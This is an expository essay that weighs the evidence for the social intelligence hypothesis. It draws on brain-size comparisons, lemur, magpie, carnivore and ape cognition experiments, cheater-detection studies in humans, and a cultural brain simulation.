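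Byrne agrees with Shultz and Dunbar that relative brain size shows how heavy a burden the brain is, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that it is good evidence about selection pressures but a poor measure of intelligence. For example, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, brain size relative to body size does not match the cognitive abilities of gorillas and capuchin monkeys.

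Marmosets may have evolved smaller bodies because small size became advantageous, while their brains shrank more slowly. The brain would then have become a greater burden relative to the body without any new demand for intelligence. Selection may still have kept the brain from shrinking further, but that is a weaker claim than saying that selection enlarged it.

*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* argues for measuring particular parts of the brain, on the grounds that specific regions and mental operations capture the link with ecology better than whole-brain size does. This approach has not yet settled the disagreement. DeCasien and colleagues report that solitary primates have an enlarged hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, perhaps because they have to find scattered mates. Grabowski and colleagues cite a study of 43 species that instead linked hippocampus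 size to group size and home range.

Hippocampus size also fits poorly with the theory that fruit-eaters need large brains to remember where fruit is. DeCasien and colleagues report that the hippocampus tends to be smaller in species with richer diets, though these include insect-eaters, which may catch prey as they come across it rather than remember where to find it. They think vision may explain more. Visual areas make up over half of the neocortex in some monkeys and apes, and the relative size of two visual structures accounts for about 35–45% of the variation in relative brain size across primates. Larger groups and richer diets both go with larger visual systems in species active by day, and with larger smell systems in nocturnal species. Primates may therefore have evolved bigger brains partly to pick out ripe fruit or read a companion's face, without getting better at reasoning about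 fruit or companions.

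## Do more social animals think better?

Researchers can also test animals directly instead of measuring their brains. If group life favoured intelligence, species with more demanding societies should do better, at least on social tests. If the ability is general, they should also do better on non-social tasks, such as opening boxes and getting around barriers.

Lemurs suit such a comparison because the species that live in larger groups do not have larger brains, so researchers can separate the effects of group size from those of brain size. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013), MacLean, Sandel and colleagues tested six species at the Duke Lemur Center in North Carolina.

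In the social test, 60 lemurs could steal food from two people, who each guarded a tray. One person could see her tray and snatched it away if the lemur approached. The other couldn't see hers, so the lemur could eat from it. In the easiest version, one person had her back turned. In the next, both sat in profile, and one had her tray behind her head. In the hardest, both faced the food, but one wore a headband over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. The lemurs chose correctly in 68%, 62% and 51% of trials, respectively, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

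| Species | Typical group size | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-tailed lemur | 15.6 | 75% |
| Black lemur | 9.9 | 58% |
| Brown lemur | 8.5 | 63% |
| Coquerel's sifaka | 6.1 | 64% |
| Ruffed lemur | 5.4 | 48% |
| Mongoose lemur | 3.0 | 55% |

Species from larger groups did better, by about 1.65 percentage points for each extra group member. Species with larger brains did not.

The non-social test used a clear plastic cylinder with food inside. An impulsive animal reaches straight for the food and hits the plastic, while one with more self-control goes round to the open end. The lemurs went round on 55% of trials, and species from larger groups did no better than the rest. Among the 26 lemurs that took both tests, the two scores were unrelated. MacLean and colleagues concluded that the differences between species were specific to social thinking.

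The cylinder result is weak evidence that group size has no effect on that test. The estimated effect was 0.65 percentage points per group member, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the true effect could be as large as the one in the food-stealing test. Six species are too few to show that group life affects one ability and not the other.

The food-stealing result also depends on how one measures group size. Fichtel and colleagues put the average group size of ruffed lemurs at 24, not 5.4. Ruffed lemurs sometimes split into small parties and rejoin, so the two figures probably measure different things. Using 24 instead of 5.4 changes the correlation between group size and food-stealing scores across the six species from 0.79 to −0.21.

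Tests that involve people raise a further difficulty, because species may react differently to humans. In Fichtel and colleagues' tests, lemurs did as well as monkeys on the mentalising tasks and better than apes. Since apes show good evidence of mentalising in other studies, these tasks probably measure other things as well.

### Self-control and puzzle boxes

*Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* describes a much larger study of self-control that MacLean later led, covering 567 animals from 36 species. Besides the cylinder task, it used one in which an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then sees it moved to another and has to resist searching the old place. Species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates, but species that live in larger groups did not. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues,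 2026) reports that absolute brain size also predicted performance.

This suggests that diet explains self-control better than social life does, but it is not clear how much thinking the cylinder task requires. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018), great tits, whose brains are 0.1% the size of a chimpanzee's, succeeded on 80% of trials, almost as often as crows and apes. Most researchers let animals practise on an opaque cylinder first, so an animal may pass the real test by repeating a movement it has learned. The link with diet is also inconsistent. Among pheasants, the birds that did badly on such tasks had more varied diets.

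Other measures of social life give the hypothesis more support. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) cites a study in which primates whose groups split and rejoin had better self-control than primates in stable groups. It also cites experiments in which pinyon jays, highly social members of the crow family, did better than less social relatives at learning that a rule had reversed. The jays were also better at transitive inference, such as working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. This ability would help a bird learn its place in a large flock by watching others fight.

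Carnivores range from solitary bears to mongooses in groups of more than 20. *Big Cat Coalitions* cites an experiment in which researchers offered 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species their favourite food in a steel-mesh box that opened with a sliding bolt. Forty-nine animals opened it, including nine of the 13 bears and seven of the 13 members of the raccoon family, but none of the five mongooses. Species with larger brains for their body size did better. Group size made no difference, even after the researchers accounted for how skilfully each animal used its paws.

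The mongooses' failure means little by itself. If each had the same 35% chance as the average animal, all five would fail about one time in nine. The overall result is stronger evidence against the idea that social life made carnivores better at solving problems in general. It does not show whether social carnivores are better at dealing with each other.

Comparisons within a single family of carnivores have given the hypothesis more support. *Big Cat Coalitions* reports that lions, the only cats that live in prides, did better on a puzzle box than leopards and tigers. It also reports that the front of the brain is relatively larger in spotted hyenas, whose clans resemble monkey societies, than in less social hyenas. But each comparison has only one highly social species, which may differ from its relatives for many reasons besides its social life.

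The biologist Kay Holekamp and her colleagues gave puzzle boxes to wild spotted hyenas, and the hyenas that tried the most kinds of action were the most successful. Their success may reflect intelligence, or it may reflect curiosity and persistence. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes a similar doubt about meerkats, because the researchers who tested them suspected that the animals had succeeded through sheer persistence.

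### Magpies in large groups

Species differ in their hands, eyes and diets, which complicates comparisons between them. Researchers can avoid much of this variation by comparing animals of the same species that live in groups of different sizes. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness in Australian magpies*, Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018) tested 56 wild magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds.

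The magpies were given four tasks with mozzarella as the reward. They had to reach the cheese inside a clear cylinder, learn which of two shades of blue marked the lid that hid it, learn the opposite when the researchers switched the colours, and remember which of eight wells contained it. Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks, and birds that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Since no task involved another magpie, living in a larger group seems to be linked to more than social skill in this species. The birds' scores were very similar when the researchers repeated the tests two weeks later with different-looking equipment.

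Ashton and colleagues found that differences in weight, speed at finding food, fear of new objects and time spent on the tasks did not explain why birds in larger groups did better. However, Smulders (2018) argues in *Smarter through group living?* that birds in larger groups may have wanted the cheese more. There is more competition for food in a large group, and a hungrier bird may concentrate harder. Ashton and colleagues could have tested this by offering each bird unlimited food and measuring how much it ate.

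Smulders also suggests that magpies may form larger groups where food is harder to find. The 14 groups lived in similar parkland, but each had its own territory. If food was harder to find in some of the large groups' territories, foraging might account for the birds' skill.

The researchers also tested young magpies as they grew up. At 100 days after leaving the nest, those from large groups did no better than those from small ones. At 200 and 300 days they did much better, although these results come from only 15 and 10 birds. Genes are unlikely to explain the difference, because more than 82% of chicks have a father from another group, which keeps the groups genetically similar. Growing up in a large group seems to make a magpie better at these tasks. But hunger could produce the same pattern, since young magpies face more competition for food once their parents stop feeding them.

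A later study of the same population, *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, again found that group size predicted performance at 300 days, but not at 200. A bird's own interactions predicted performance better than group size did. Fledglings did well if they responded to the calls of many group members, or if many group members were aggressive to them. A fledgling that receives a lot of aggression presumably has to learn whom to avoid. Interactions with birds outside the group seem not to matter, according to *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*.

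Ashton and colleagues' 2018 experiment also offers evidence on whether selection could favour intelligence. Among 22 females, those with better scores hatched more clutches and raised more young to independence, regardless of group size. Researchers have rarely measured such a benefit in wild animals. Smulders suspects that hunger might explain this link too, if mothers who want food more also bring more of it to their chicks. Among the 11 females with feeding data, those with better scores tended to feed their chicks more often (a correlation of 0.53), but this could be due to chance in such a small sample.

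### Learning during life or evolving over generations

The social intelligence hypothesis is about selection over many generations, whereas the young magpies seem to have changed within a year. If group life trains each animal, species could perform differently even if they inherit the same abilities. Suppose all lemurs are born equally able to learn what people can see, but growing up with 15 companions gives more practice than growing up with two. Ring-tailed lemurs would then steal food better than mongoose lemurs. The Duke Lemur Center keeps its animals in groups typical of their species where it can, so MacLean and colleagues could not rule out this explanation.

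In *Social Network Size Affects Neural Circuits in Macaques*, Sallet, Mars and colleagues (2011) scanned 23 laboratory macaques that had been living in groups of different sizes. Monkeys in larger groups had more grey matter in a region at the front of the brain and in part of the superior temporal sulcus, a fold in the side of the brain that responds when a monkey watches others interact. According to *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*, the groups had one to seven members, and their sizes depended on the needs of other experiments.

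The monkeys didn't choose their groups, so naturally sociable monkeys with unusual brains are unlikely to have gathered in the larger ones. Sallet and colleagues therefore concluded that group size had changed the monkeys' brains. But *Neurobiological Bases of Social Networks* notes that the study did not follow individual monkeys' brains over time.

Testard, Brent and colleagues (2022), in *Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society*, studied macaques that roam freely on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. They observed the adults of one group for three months and later scanned their brains. In 67 adults, those with more grooming partners had a larger region of the superior temporal sulcus, close to the region identified in the laboratory study, and a larger region of the insula involved in friendly behaviour. The size of these regions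 was not related to social rank or to having well-connected friends.

The correlations were 0.38 and 0.35. These figures probably overstate the link, because the researchers identified the regions by their correlation with the number of grooming partners. All the monkeys belonged to the same group, so the study concerns personal ties, not group size. The correlations could arise because grooming many partners enlarges these regions, or because monkeys born with larger ones make friends more easily.

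Testard and colleagues also studied infants, whose social world depends largely on their mothers. These regions were not larger in infants whose mothers had many partners. This suggests that the difference develops later, through experience, but the study included only 20 infants and had no data on the infants' own interactions.

Some animals clearly develop different brains when they grow up in groups. Desert locusts can grow up alone or in swarms, and Ashton, Thornton and Ridley cite a study in which the swarming ones had larger brains. Both kinds belong to one species, so the difference arises during development. Many experiments with mammals are harder to interpret. Rats raised alone often learn worse than rats raised with companions, but isolation is stressful, and stress alone might impair their learning.

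To separate the effects of training from those of evolution, researchers could raise several species in groups of the same size and see whether the usual differences between them persist. Within a species, they could move eggs between large and small groups, as Ashton and colleagues propose in their review. If the chicks perform like the birds that raised them, the difference comes from the group they grew up in.

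Learning during life is compatible with selection, which may have favoured animals that learn a lot from their companions. This is roughly what the cultural intelligence hypothesis claims. Supporting it requires evidence that some lineages have evolved to gain more than others from the same social experience. A correlation between group size and performance within one species cannot show this.

### Clever loners and large crowds

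Solitary animals with large brains are a problem for the hypothesis. Most octopuses and squid live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat each other, so they have little chance to learn from their elders or form lasting relationships. Yet they have some of the largest brains for their body size among invertebrates, and their behaviour can be as complex as that of birds and mammals.

Basava and colleagues compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Before the analysis, they registered predictions from a mathematical model in which brains grow when learning brings in enough food to fuel them, whether or not animals learn from each other. As they predicted, species in shallow water and on the seafloor had larger brains, but more social species did not. The finding about social species is a weak test, because these animals are mostly solitary and vary little in social life.

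Octopuses last shared an ancestor with monkeys more than 500 million years ago, so different pressures could have enlarged octopus brains. Bears are much more closely related to monkeys and are mostly solitary, yet they opened the puzzle boxes more often than any other carnivore family, and some bear species use tools.

Orang-utans are even harder to set aside because they are primates. They are mostly solitary, yet their brains are as large as those of chimpanzees. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that they inherited their intelligence from more social ancestors, which may be true, but selection should have shrunk a brain that uses so much energy once it was no longer useful. Orang-utans must therefore still benefit from a large brain in their present life. If it helps them find food, then the need to find food might also have enlarged it.

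Some animals also live in large groups without being especially clever. Basava and colleagues report that birds in groups of 5 to 30 tend to have larger brains for their size than either solitary birds or birds in large flocks. Among whales and dolphins, too, species in mid-sized groups have the largest brains. This is stronger evidence against group size as a measure than against the hypothesis, since Humphrey's argument applied only to companions who know each other. Reptiles fit the hypothesis less well, because solitary species have larger brains than social ones.

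The evidence as a whole still leans towards some link. Basava and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found more social animals generally do better. The link appeared between species, within species and during development, and it was about as strong in other animals as in primates. But nearly all the data came from mammals and birds, and pooling results can't separate the effects of training from those of evolution.

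### Which relationships count?

Supporters often explain the exceptions by saying that the quality of relationships matters more than their number. A bird that cooperates with one mate for years may face harder social problems than a bird in a flock of thousands. This idea is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. Bat species with monogamous females have larger brains than species with promiscuous ones. Primates that live mostly with non-kin have particularly large brains, perhaps because unrelated companions have more conflicts to manage.

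*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* argues that the usual experiments seriously underestimate how hard it is to keep up close relationships. It notes that in baboons, dolphins and other animals, individuals with more social partners live longer and have more surviving young, benefits that cylinder experiments would not detect. These findings show that relationships are valuable, but not that they require much intelligence, since a healthy baboon from a powerful family may attract partners without being clever.

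Appealing to quality is a problem because it can be defined in so many ways. Researchers have proposed lasting pair bonds, groups that split and rejoin, low kinship and the number of grooming partners, among others. A clever species will probably score highly on at least one of these. If a mother bear's bond with her cubs also counts as a demanding relationship, nearly every mammal has one, and no clever mammal could be a counterexample.

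Trying several measures also makes a chance finding more likely. If a researcher tries six unrelated measures that have no real effect, the probability that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion, as it did with the magpies. Fledglings did better if more group members were aggressive to them, but in *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, birds involved in aggression with more group members did worse. Both results may be real, because the second measure also includes aggression that a bird starts. But someone who chose between the measures after seeing the results could argue either that conflict improves cognition or that it impairs it.

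An explanation based on the quality of relationships can be tested if researchers decide which relationships are demanding before they know which animals are clever. Macaques suit this test because some species have strict hierarchies, while others are more tolerant and mix more freely. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found that the two kinds differ in temperament but are about equally good at mentalising, even though the tolerant species might be expected to be better at it because they have more varied dealings with each other.

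## Did social pressure produce a general intelligence or a specialised one?

The lemurs' food-stealing scores suggested a specialised social skill, while the magpies' scores suggested an ability used in many tasks. Even strong social pressure could explain abilities such as making tools and doing mathematics only if it made primates better at thinking in general, not just at handling their companions.

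Some skills are neither clearly social nor clearly physical. Byrne asks which aptitude an animal shows when it learns a valuable feeding skill by watching a companion. Perhaps selection favoured learning from others, and animals gained practical skills that their companions already had.

These possibilities differ in whether skill at one kind of problem should transfer to another. A test could give a puzzle box to two related monkey species, only one of which has a long history of demanding group life. If group life produced specialised social skills, the two species should do equally well. If it produced a general ability, the social species should open the box sooner, even when each monkey works alone. If it produced a capacity to learn from others, the social species should do better mainly after watching a skilled companion or growing up among skilled elders.

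### Catching cheats with four cards

The best-known evidence that social pressure produced a specialised intelligence comes from research on humans. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the mind contains many evolved programs, each suited to a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly. In the strong version, which *Reason and less* calls massive modularity, the mind consists of thousands of such programs, or modules. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) chose social exchange as their first test case, partly because all human economic activity depends on it.

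In a social exchange, each side provides a benefit on condition that the other does something in return. Exchange cannot evolve if people keep helping those who take the benefit and give nothing back. Cosmides and Tooby therefore predicted that people would be unusually good at detecting cheats.

They tested this with a puzzle devised by Peter Wason, who also devised the number-rule experiment that Humphrey had used. In the standard version, described in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other. Participants are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

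Testing the rule requires turning over the A, because the number behind it might not be a 4, and the 7, because there might be an A behind it. The T doesn't matter, and neither does the 4, since the rule allows other letters to go with a 4. Only about 10% of people choose exactly the A and the 7.

If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", the cards to turn over are "beer" and "16". The logic is the same, with beer in place of the A and the 16-year-old in place of the 7, but *Reason and less* puts the success rate on such rules at around 80%.

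Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that 5–30% of people solve the puzzle when the rule only describes something, and 65–80% when breaking the rule means cheating in an exchange. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people do badly with an everyday rule about drinking orange juice with cereal but well with a made-up one that promises cassava root to anyone who gets a facial tattoo. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern as students in industrial societies.

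Rules like the cassava one also show that people aren't just being more logical. Someone who cheats the giver takes the cassava without getting a tattoo, so to catch cheats you should check the people who took cassava and the people without tattoos. But under a strict reading of the rule, only a tattooed person who gets no cassava breaks it. When experimenters used rules arranged this way, people chose the cards that would expose a cheat, even though that is the wrong answer in logic.

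Many critics accept these results but attribute them to a broader skill. Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people are good at reasoning about permission in general, whether or not anybody can cheat. They pointed out that people also do well with safety rules, such as wearing a gas mask when working with toxic gases. Cosmides and colleagues reply that people have a separate specialisation for hazards, and that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange without impairing reasoning about precautions.

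To test the permission theory, Cosmides and colleagues gave students one of three laws of an imaginary tribe, with 25 students for each law. Each law required anyone who did a certain activity to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around their ankle. When the activity was going out at night, 80% of the students chose the right cards, compared with 52% for staying home at night and 44% for taking out the garbage. All three laws are about permission, so Cheng and Holyoak's theory predicts equal scores. But students value going out, so only the first law controls access to a benefit that somebody might take without tying on the rock.

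The drop from 80% to 52% is good evidence that benefits matter, but 52% and 44% are still well above the 5–30% for descriptive rules. Either some students saw a benefit in staying home, or permission rules help people somewhat even when nobody benefits. The permission theory may be incomplete rather than wrong.

Cosmides and colleagues also found that people stop searching for violations that would be accidental, would not benefit the violator, or would be hard to commit. They take this as evidence of a mechanism specialised for identifying cheats. But someone with an ordinary understanding of motives might also see that there was no cheat to look for in these cases. The brain-damage evidence is harder to explain that way.

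Whatever the mechanism, skill at spotting cheats transfers poorly to other problems. In the Wason selection task, most people can catch the underage drinker but miss the 7 in the version with letters and numbers, although the two problems have the same logical form. This counts against Humphrey's idea that social thinking readily carries over to other subjects. It is weak evidence about why brains grew, because a cheat detector might need very little brain tissue. Cosmides and colleagues also accept that the mind has some general-purpose tools alongside its specialised ones.

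### Toddlers against apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a broader test, which compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, and six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

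If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. These are the percentages of correct responses, overall and on some of the tasks:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orang-utans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
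| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a gesture to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone tried to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children matched chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. They concluded that humans have evolved specialised skills for learning from and communicating with others.

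The contrast is less clear than it looks from the averages. The children did better than the chimpanzees on four physical tasks and worse on three, and the stick task, which had only one trial, brought the physical averages much closer together. Without it, the children would lead by about 73% to 67%. Copying makes up a third of the social average, and without it the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. With both tasks removed, the children would lead on both physical and social tasks, though by more on the social ones.

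Guessing also makes differences on the physical tasks look smaller. Suppose one animal knows the answer 60% of the time and another 20%, and both otherwise guess between two cups. They will score 80% and 60%, so a real difference of 40 points looks like 20. Guessing could produce a correct answer on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

Herrmann and colleagues themselves raise another possibility. The children were good at inferring a hidden reward from a noise and a hidden intention from a failed action, so humans may be special in understanding unseen causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that even then, the ability could have evolved for understanding people and only later spread to objects.

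The apes also had to copy and understand a member of another species, while the children did not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no sign that having a human partner affects performance. The apes were also bolder than the children in the test situation, so fear is unlikely to explain their low scores.

Within each of the three species, individuals who were better at holding back an impulse did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. This suggests that the two sets of tasks draw on partly different abilities.

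### The same tests on monkeys, lemurs and ravens

Later teams gave the same battery to other animals, and the results are hard to explain simply. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found them largely comparable to apes on both physical and social tasks (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). According to Fichtel and colleagues, chimpanzees, whose brains are almost six times as large as macaques', outperformed them only at understanding space and using tools. Ravens also did about as well as great apes (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*).

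Perhaps basic physical and social skills are old and widespread, so large brains help mainly with harder problems. The test battery may also be too crude to detect what large brains add.

The lemur results give some reason to doubt the test battery. When Fichtel and colleagues compared species on the social tasks, they left out copying a demonstrated solution, which no lemur managed. On the task of working out what a person was trying to do, mouse lemurs chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the chimpanzees in Herrmann's study. Mouse lemurs have tiny brains, so they seem more likely to be choosing the cup the person has been handling than to understand human intentions better than chimpanzees do.

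Some later results do support specialisation. Four closely related macaque species performed similarly on the physical tasks, but the more tolerant species did better on one of the social tasks and at controlling their impulses. Bonobos, like the other apes, did worse than children on the social tasks. The children's advantage in learning from others therefore still looks real, but the battery is a poor measure of how far social and physical skills have evolved separately in other species.

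### Abilities that rise together

Observing animals in the wild avoids some of the difficulties of laboratory tests, because the animals are using their abilities on problems that matter to them. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing something new, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food. They added published records of tactical deception, which gave them five measures for 62 species, and then corrected for research effort.

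Species that scored higher on one of the five measures tended to score higher on the others, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.74. If these abilities were independent modules, being good at deceiving others would not predict being good with tools. Reader and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of measures that captures as much of the variation between species as possible. It captured 65% of the variation, or 53% after they allowed for shared ancestry, compared with about a fifth if the five measures were unrelated.

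This combined score also predicted how well primates did in laboratory tests. High scores seem to have evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Reader and colleagues argue that if social demands drove primate intelligence, they must have produced abilities that extend beyond social life.

Observers' expectations could have influenced these reports as well as the deception records. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orang-utans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded primate tool use. But Reader and colleagues got equivalent results without the great apes. They also counted socially learned tool use as both social learning and tool use, which could inflate the correlation between the two. This double counting can't explain the correlation of 0.56 between tool use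 and innovation, because they removed cases that counted as both.

This is good evidence for *G*, the tendency of some species to do better than others at many things, but much weaker evidence that social life produced it. Group size accounted for only 4% of the variation in the combined score, which could easily be chance, and almost none of the variation in laboratory performance. Reader and colleagues caution that group size is a crude measure of social complexity, and that their results do not rule out a larger role for social life in human evolution.

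When they added diet and group size and allowed for ancestry, they also found that species in larger groups deceived more. They warn against giving this result much weight, because it was absent from their other analyses. If it is real, group size may be linked to a narrower social skill rather than to general intelligence, much as it seemed to be in the lemurs.

### One factor, many possible causes

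Differences among individuals also provide evidence for a general factor. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and found that individuals who did well on some tasks tended to do well on others. Burkart and colleagues reviewed such studies and found them consistent with general intelligence in both rodents and primates, but said researchers still need to check whether the statistical factor reflects general intelligence, particularly in primates.

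A shared factor can appear without a single general mechanism. Suppose there are ten small, unrelated abilities, such as keeping track of objects or moving the fingers precisely, and each measure of intelligence depends equally on six of them, picked at random. Any two measures will then share 3.6 abilities on average, and their typical correlation will be 3.6 divided by 6, or 0.6. Reader and colleagues found the same average correlation among their five measures. A statistician would extract one strong factor from such data, although none of the ten abilities is general.

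Separate modules can also evolve together. Where food is hard to extract, a species may benefit both from handling tools well and from watching skilled companions. Selection could then improve both abilities even if they were unconnected, and they would correlate as strongly as if one mechanism produced both.

Reader and colleagues accept that correlations can neither prove nor disprove modularity. They consider a general process the simpler explanation, but suspect that both shared and specialised processes are involved. Their results do count against the extreme view that each ability evolves independently of the others. To learn more, researchers would have to change one ability, for instance by training or selective breeding, and see whether the others change too.

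### Two versions of cultural intelligence

The cultural intelligence hypothesis explains how a social skill could produce general competence. Burkart and colleagues favour it because young animals depend on social input to build the skills they need to survive. In *Social learning and evolution* (2011), van Schaik and Burkart argue that learning from others is often more efficient than exploring alone, so animals with more opportunities to learn socially should acquire more skills. The evidence they cite comes from comparisons among wild ape populations, experiments that deprive animals of company, and apes raised by humans.

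The argument so far concerns what an animal learns during its life. The evolutionary claim is that selection for social learning also improves individual learning, which would make sense if both need good attention and memory. If the claim is right, a species with a long history of social learning should be better at solving unfamiliar problems without help.

Michael Tomasello's group, which includes Herrmann and Call, uses the same name for a different idea about humans. Tomasello (2007) attributes what is different about human cognition to learning through other people and collaborating with them, "not more individual brainpower". On this view the evolved skills are specialised, and general competence comes later, from language, number systems and other things that earlier generations worked out. Herrmann and colleagues think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few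 distinctively human mental skills.

For example, two-year-olds were no better than chimpanzees at comparing and adding quantities, but most will later learn written arithmetic, which no chimpanzee has invented. Spatial thinking may develop similarly. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study in which young children preferred the same ways of orienting themselves as great apes, while older children's preferences matched their culture.

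In van Schaik's version, therefore, animals inherit brains that are better at every kind of learning, whereas in Tomasello's, people inherit a talent for acquiring culture, which then supplies much of their general ability. The children's results fit Tomasello's version well, but they come from a single age. To show that social learning is responsible for later gains on physical tasks, researchers would have to follow children as they grow and distinguish the skills they learn from other people and those they would have worked out alone.

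### A model of brains filled by other people

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses a computer simulation to test whether learning from others could make brains grow. In the model, brains store useful knowledge, but larger brains raise the risk of death. An individual with an empty brain of size *b* has a *b*²/10,000 chance of dying before it breeds, which is 1% for size 10, 25% for size 50 and 100% for size 100. Knowledge reduces this risk, but brain size limits how much an individual can hold.

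The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, who have tiny brains and learn only by themselves. It runs for 200,000 generations, in which each individual goes through the same stages:

1. It inherits its brain size and learning habits from one parent, with occasional mutations.
2. It learns from that parent or by itself.
3. It may learn again, either by itself or from another member of the parent's generation.
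4. It has a 10% chance of moving to another group.
5. It dies, or survives and has a chance to breed. More knowledge improves its chances of both surviving and breeding.

Individuals who learn alone acquire, on average, a fixed fraction *ζ* of what their brain can hold. Those who learn from someone else acquire, on average, a fraction *τ* of what that person knows. Copying therefore pays when

*τ* × (the other's knowledge) > *ζ* × (one's own brain size)

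A lone learner with a brain of size 20 and *ζ* = 0.5 acquires 10 units of knowledge on average. With *τ* = 0.9, copying someone who knows 8 units yields only 7.2, but copying someone who knows 18 yields 16.2. Copying is better than learning alone only when others in the group already know enough, so individual learners have to build up some knowledge before copying can spread.

Once it spreads, the process can reinforce itself. Some learners happen to know more than the person they copied, and the next generation can copy them. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members. The number that sets a group's capacity is 10 plus ten times its average knowledge, so it rises from 60 to 110 when average knowledge rises from 5 to 10. A larger group gives learners more people to choose from, which favours those who are good at picking a knowledgeable teacher and who spend longer learning.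 As the available knowledge grows, the benefits of a larger brain come to outweigh its disadvantages because there is more for it to store.

In most simulated species, individuals continue to learn mainly by themselves. Some species accumulate knowledge that an average individual would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering alone, but only under narrow conditions. Copying has to be almost perfect if the species starts with individual learners, and its ancestors must already have been good at learning by themselves. The environment must reward knowledge well, and breeding must not be confined to a few individuals.

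The model could also explain why brain size correlates with group size in some lineages but not others. The correlation was 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning and 0.42 among those that relied mainly on individual learning, although the model had no direct link between the two sizes programmed into it. Correlations for real primates range from 0.48 to 0.61.

The simulation matches real primates less well on the length of the juvenile period. Among real primates, larger-brained species have longer juvenile periods, with a correlation of 0.61. In the simulation, the correlation was only 0.17 among species that relied mainly on social learning, and about zero among those that relied on it moderately, a group in which Muthukrishna and colleagues place capuchins and chimpanzees. They note that the comparison is imperfect because their model represents a long juvenile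 period only as a second chance to learn from elders.

The model's main limitation on the question of generality is that it assumes the answer. In the model, a larger brain always improves individual learning, even if social learning made the brain grow. The model also treats knowledge as a single quantity, so a unit of it could be a way to crack nuts or a way to deceive a rival. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* counts such flexibility as a strength, since any demanding and useful skill that animals learn from each other, including a Machiavellian one, could drive the process. But a model with one kind of knowledge can't show whether selection for social learning would produce a general ability or a talent for copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues hope to track separate skills in future versions.

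### Sociable and solitary orang-utans

Forss and colleagues tested the assumption directly by comparing two species of orang-utan. In the wild, Sumatran orang-utans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. If the assumption is right, Sumatran orang-utans should solve problems better even when both species live in similar conditions.

Sumatran orang-utans did better than Bornean ones on cognitive tests in zoos, where the two species live in much the same way. The difference therefore probably reflects inherited abilities rather than the training that social contact provides in the wild.

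The Sumatrans also explored more cautiously, handled things less roughly and were better at holding back, so they may have solved more problems because they were calmer rather than better at working things out. The comparison also covers only two species, whose lives in the forests of Sumatra and Borneo probably differ in more than sociability. If the same advantage turned up in several other pairs of sociable and solitary relatives, it would be much harder to attribute to a local difference in food or temperament.

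## What drove brain growth in the human line?

The two orang-utan species are a small sample, and human evolution provides only one lineage, in which brains roughly tripled in size over the past four million years. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that what enlarged the brains of other primates may not have enlarged ours. Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size in monkeys would not establish why human brains grew.

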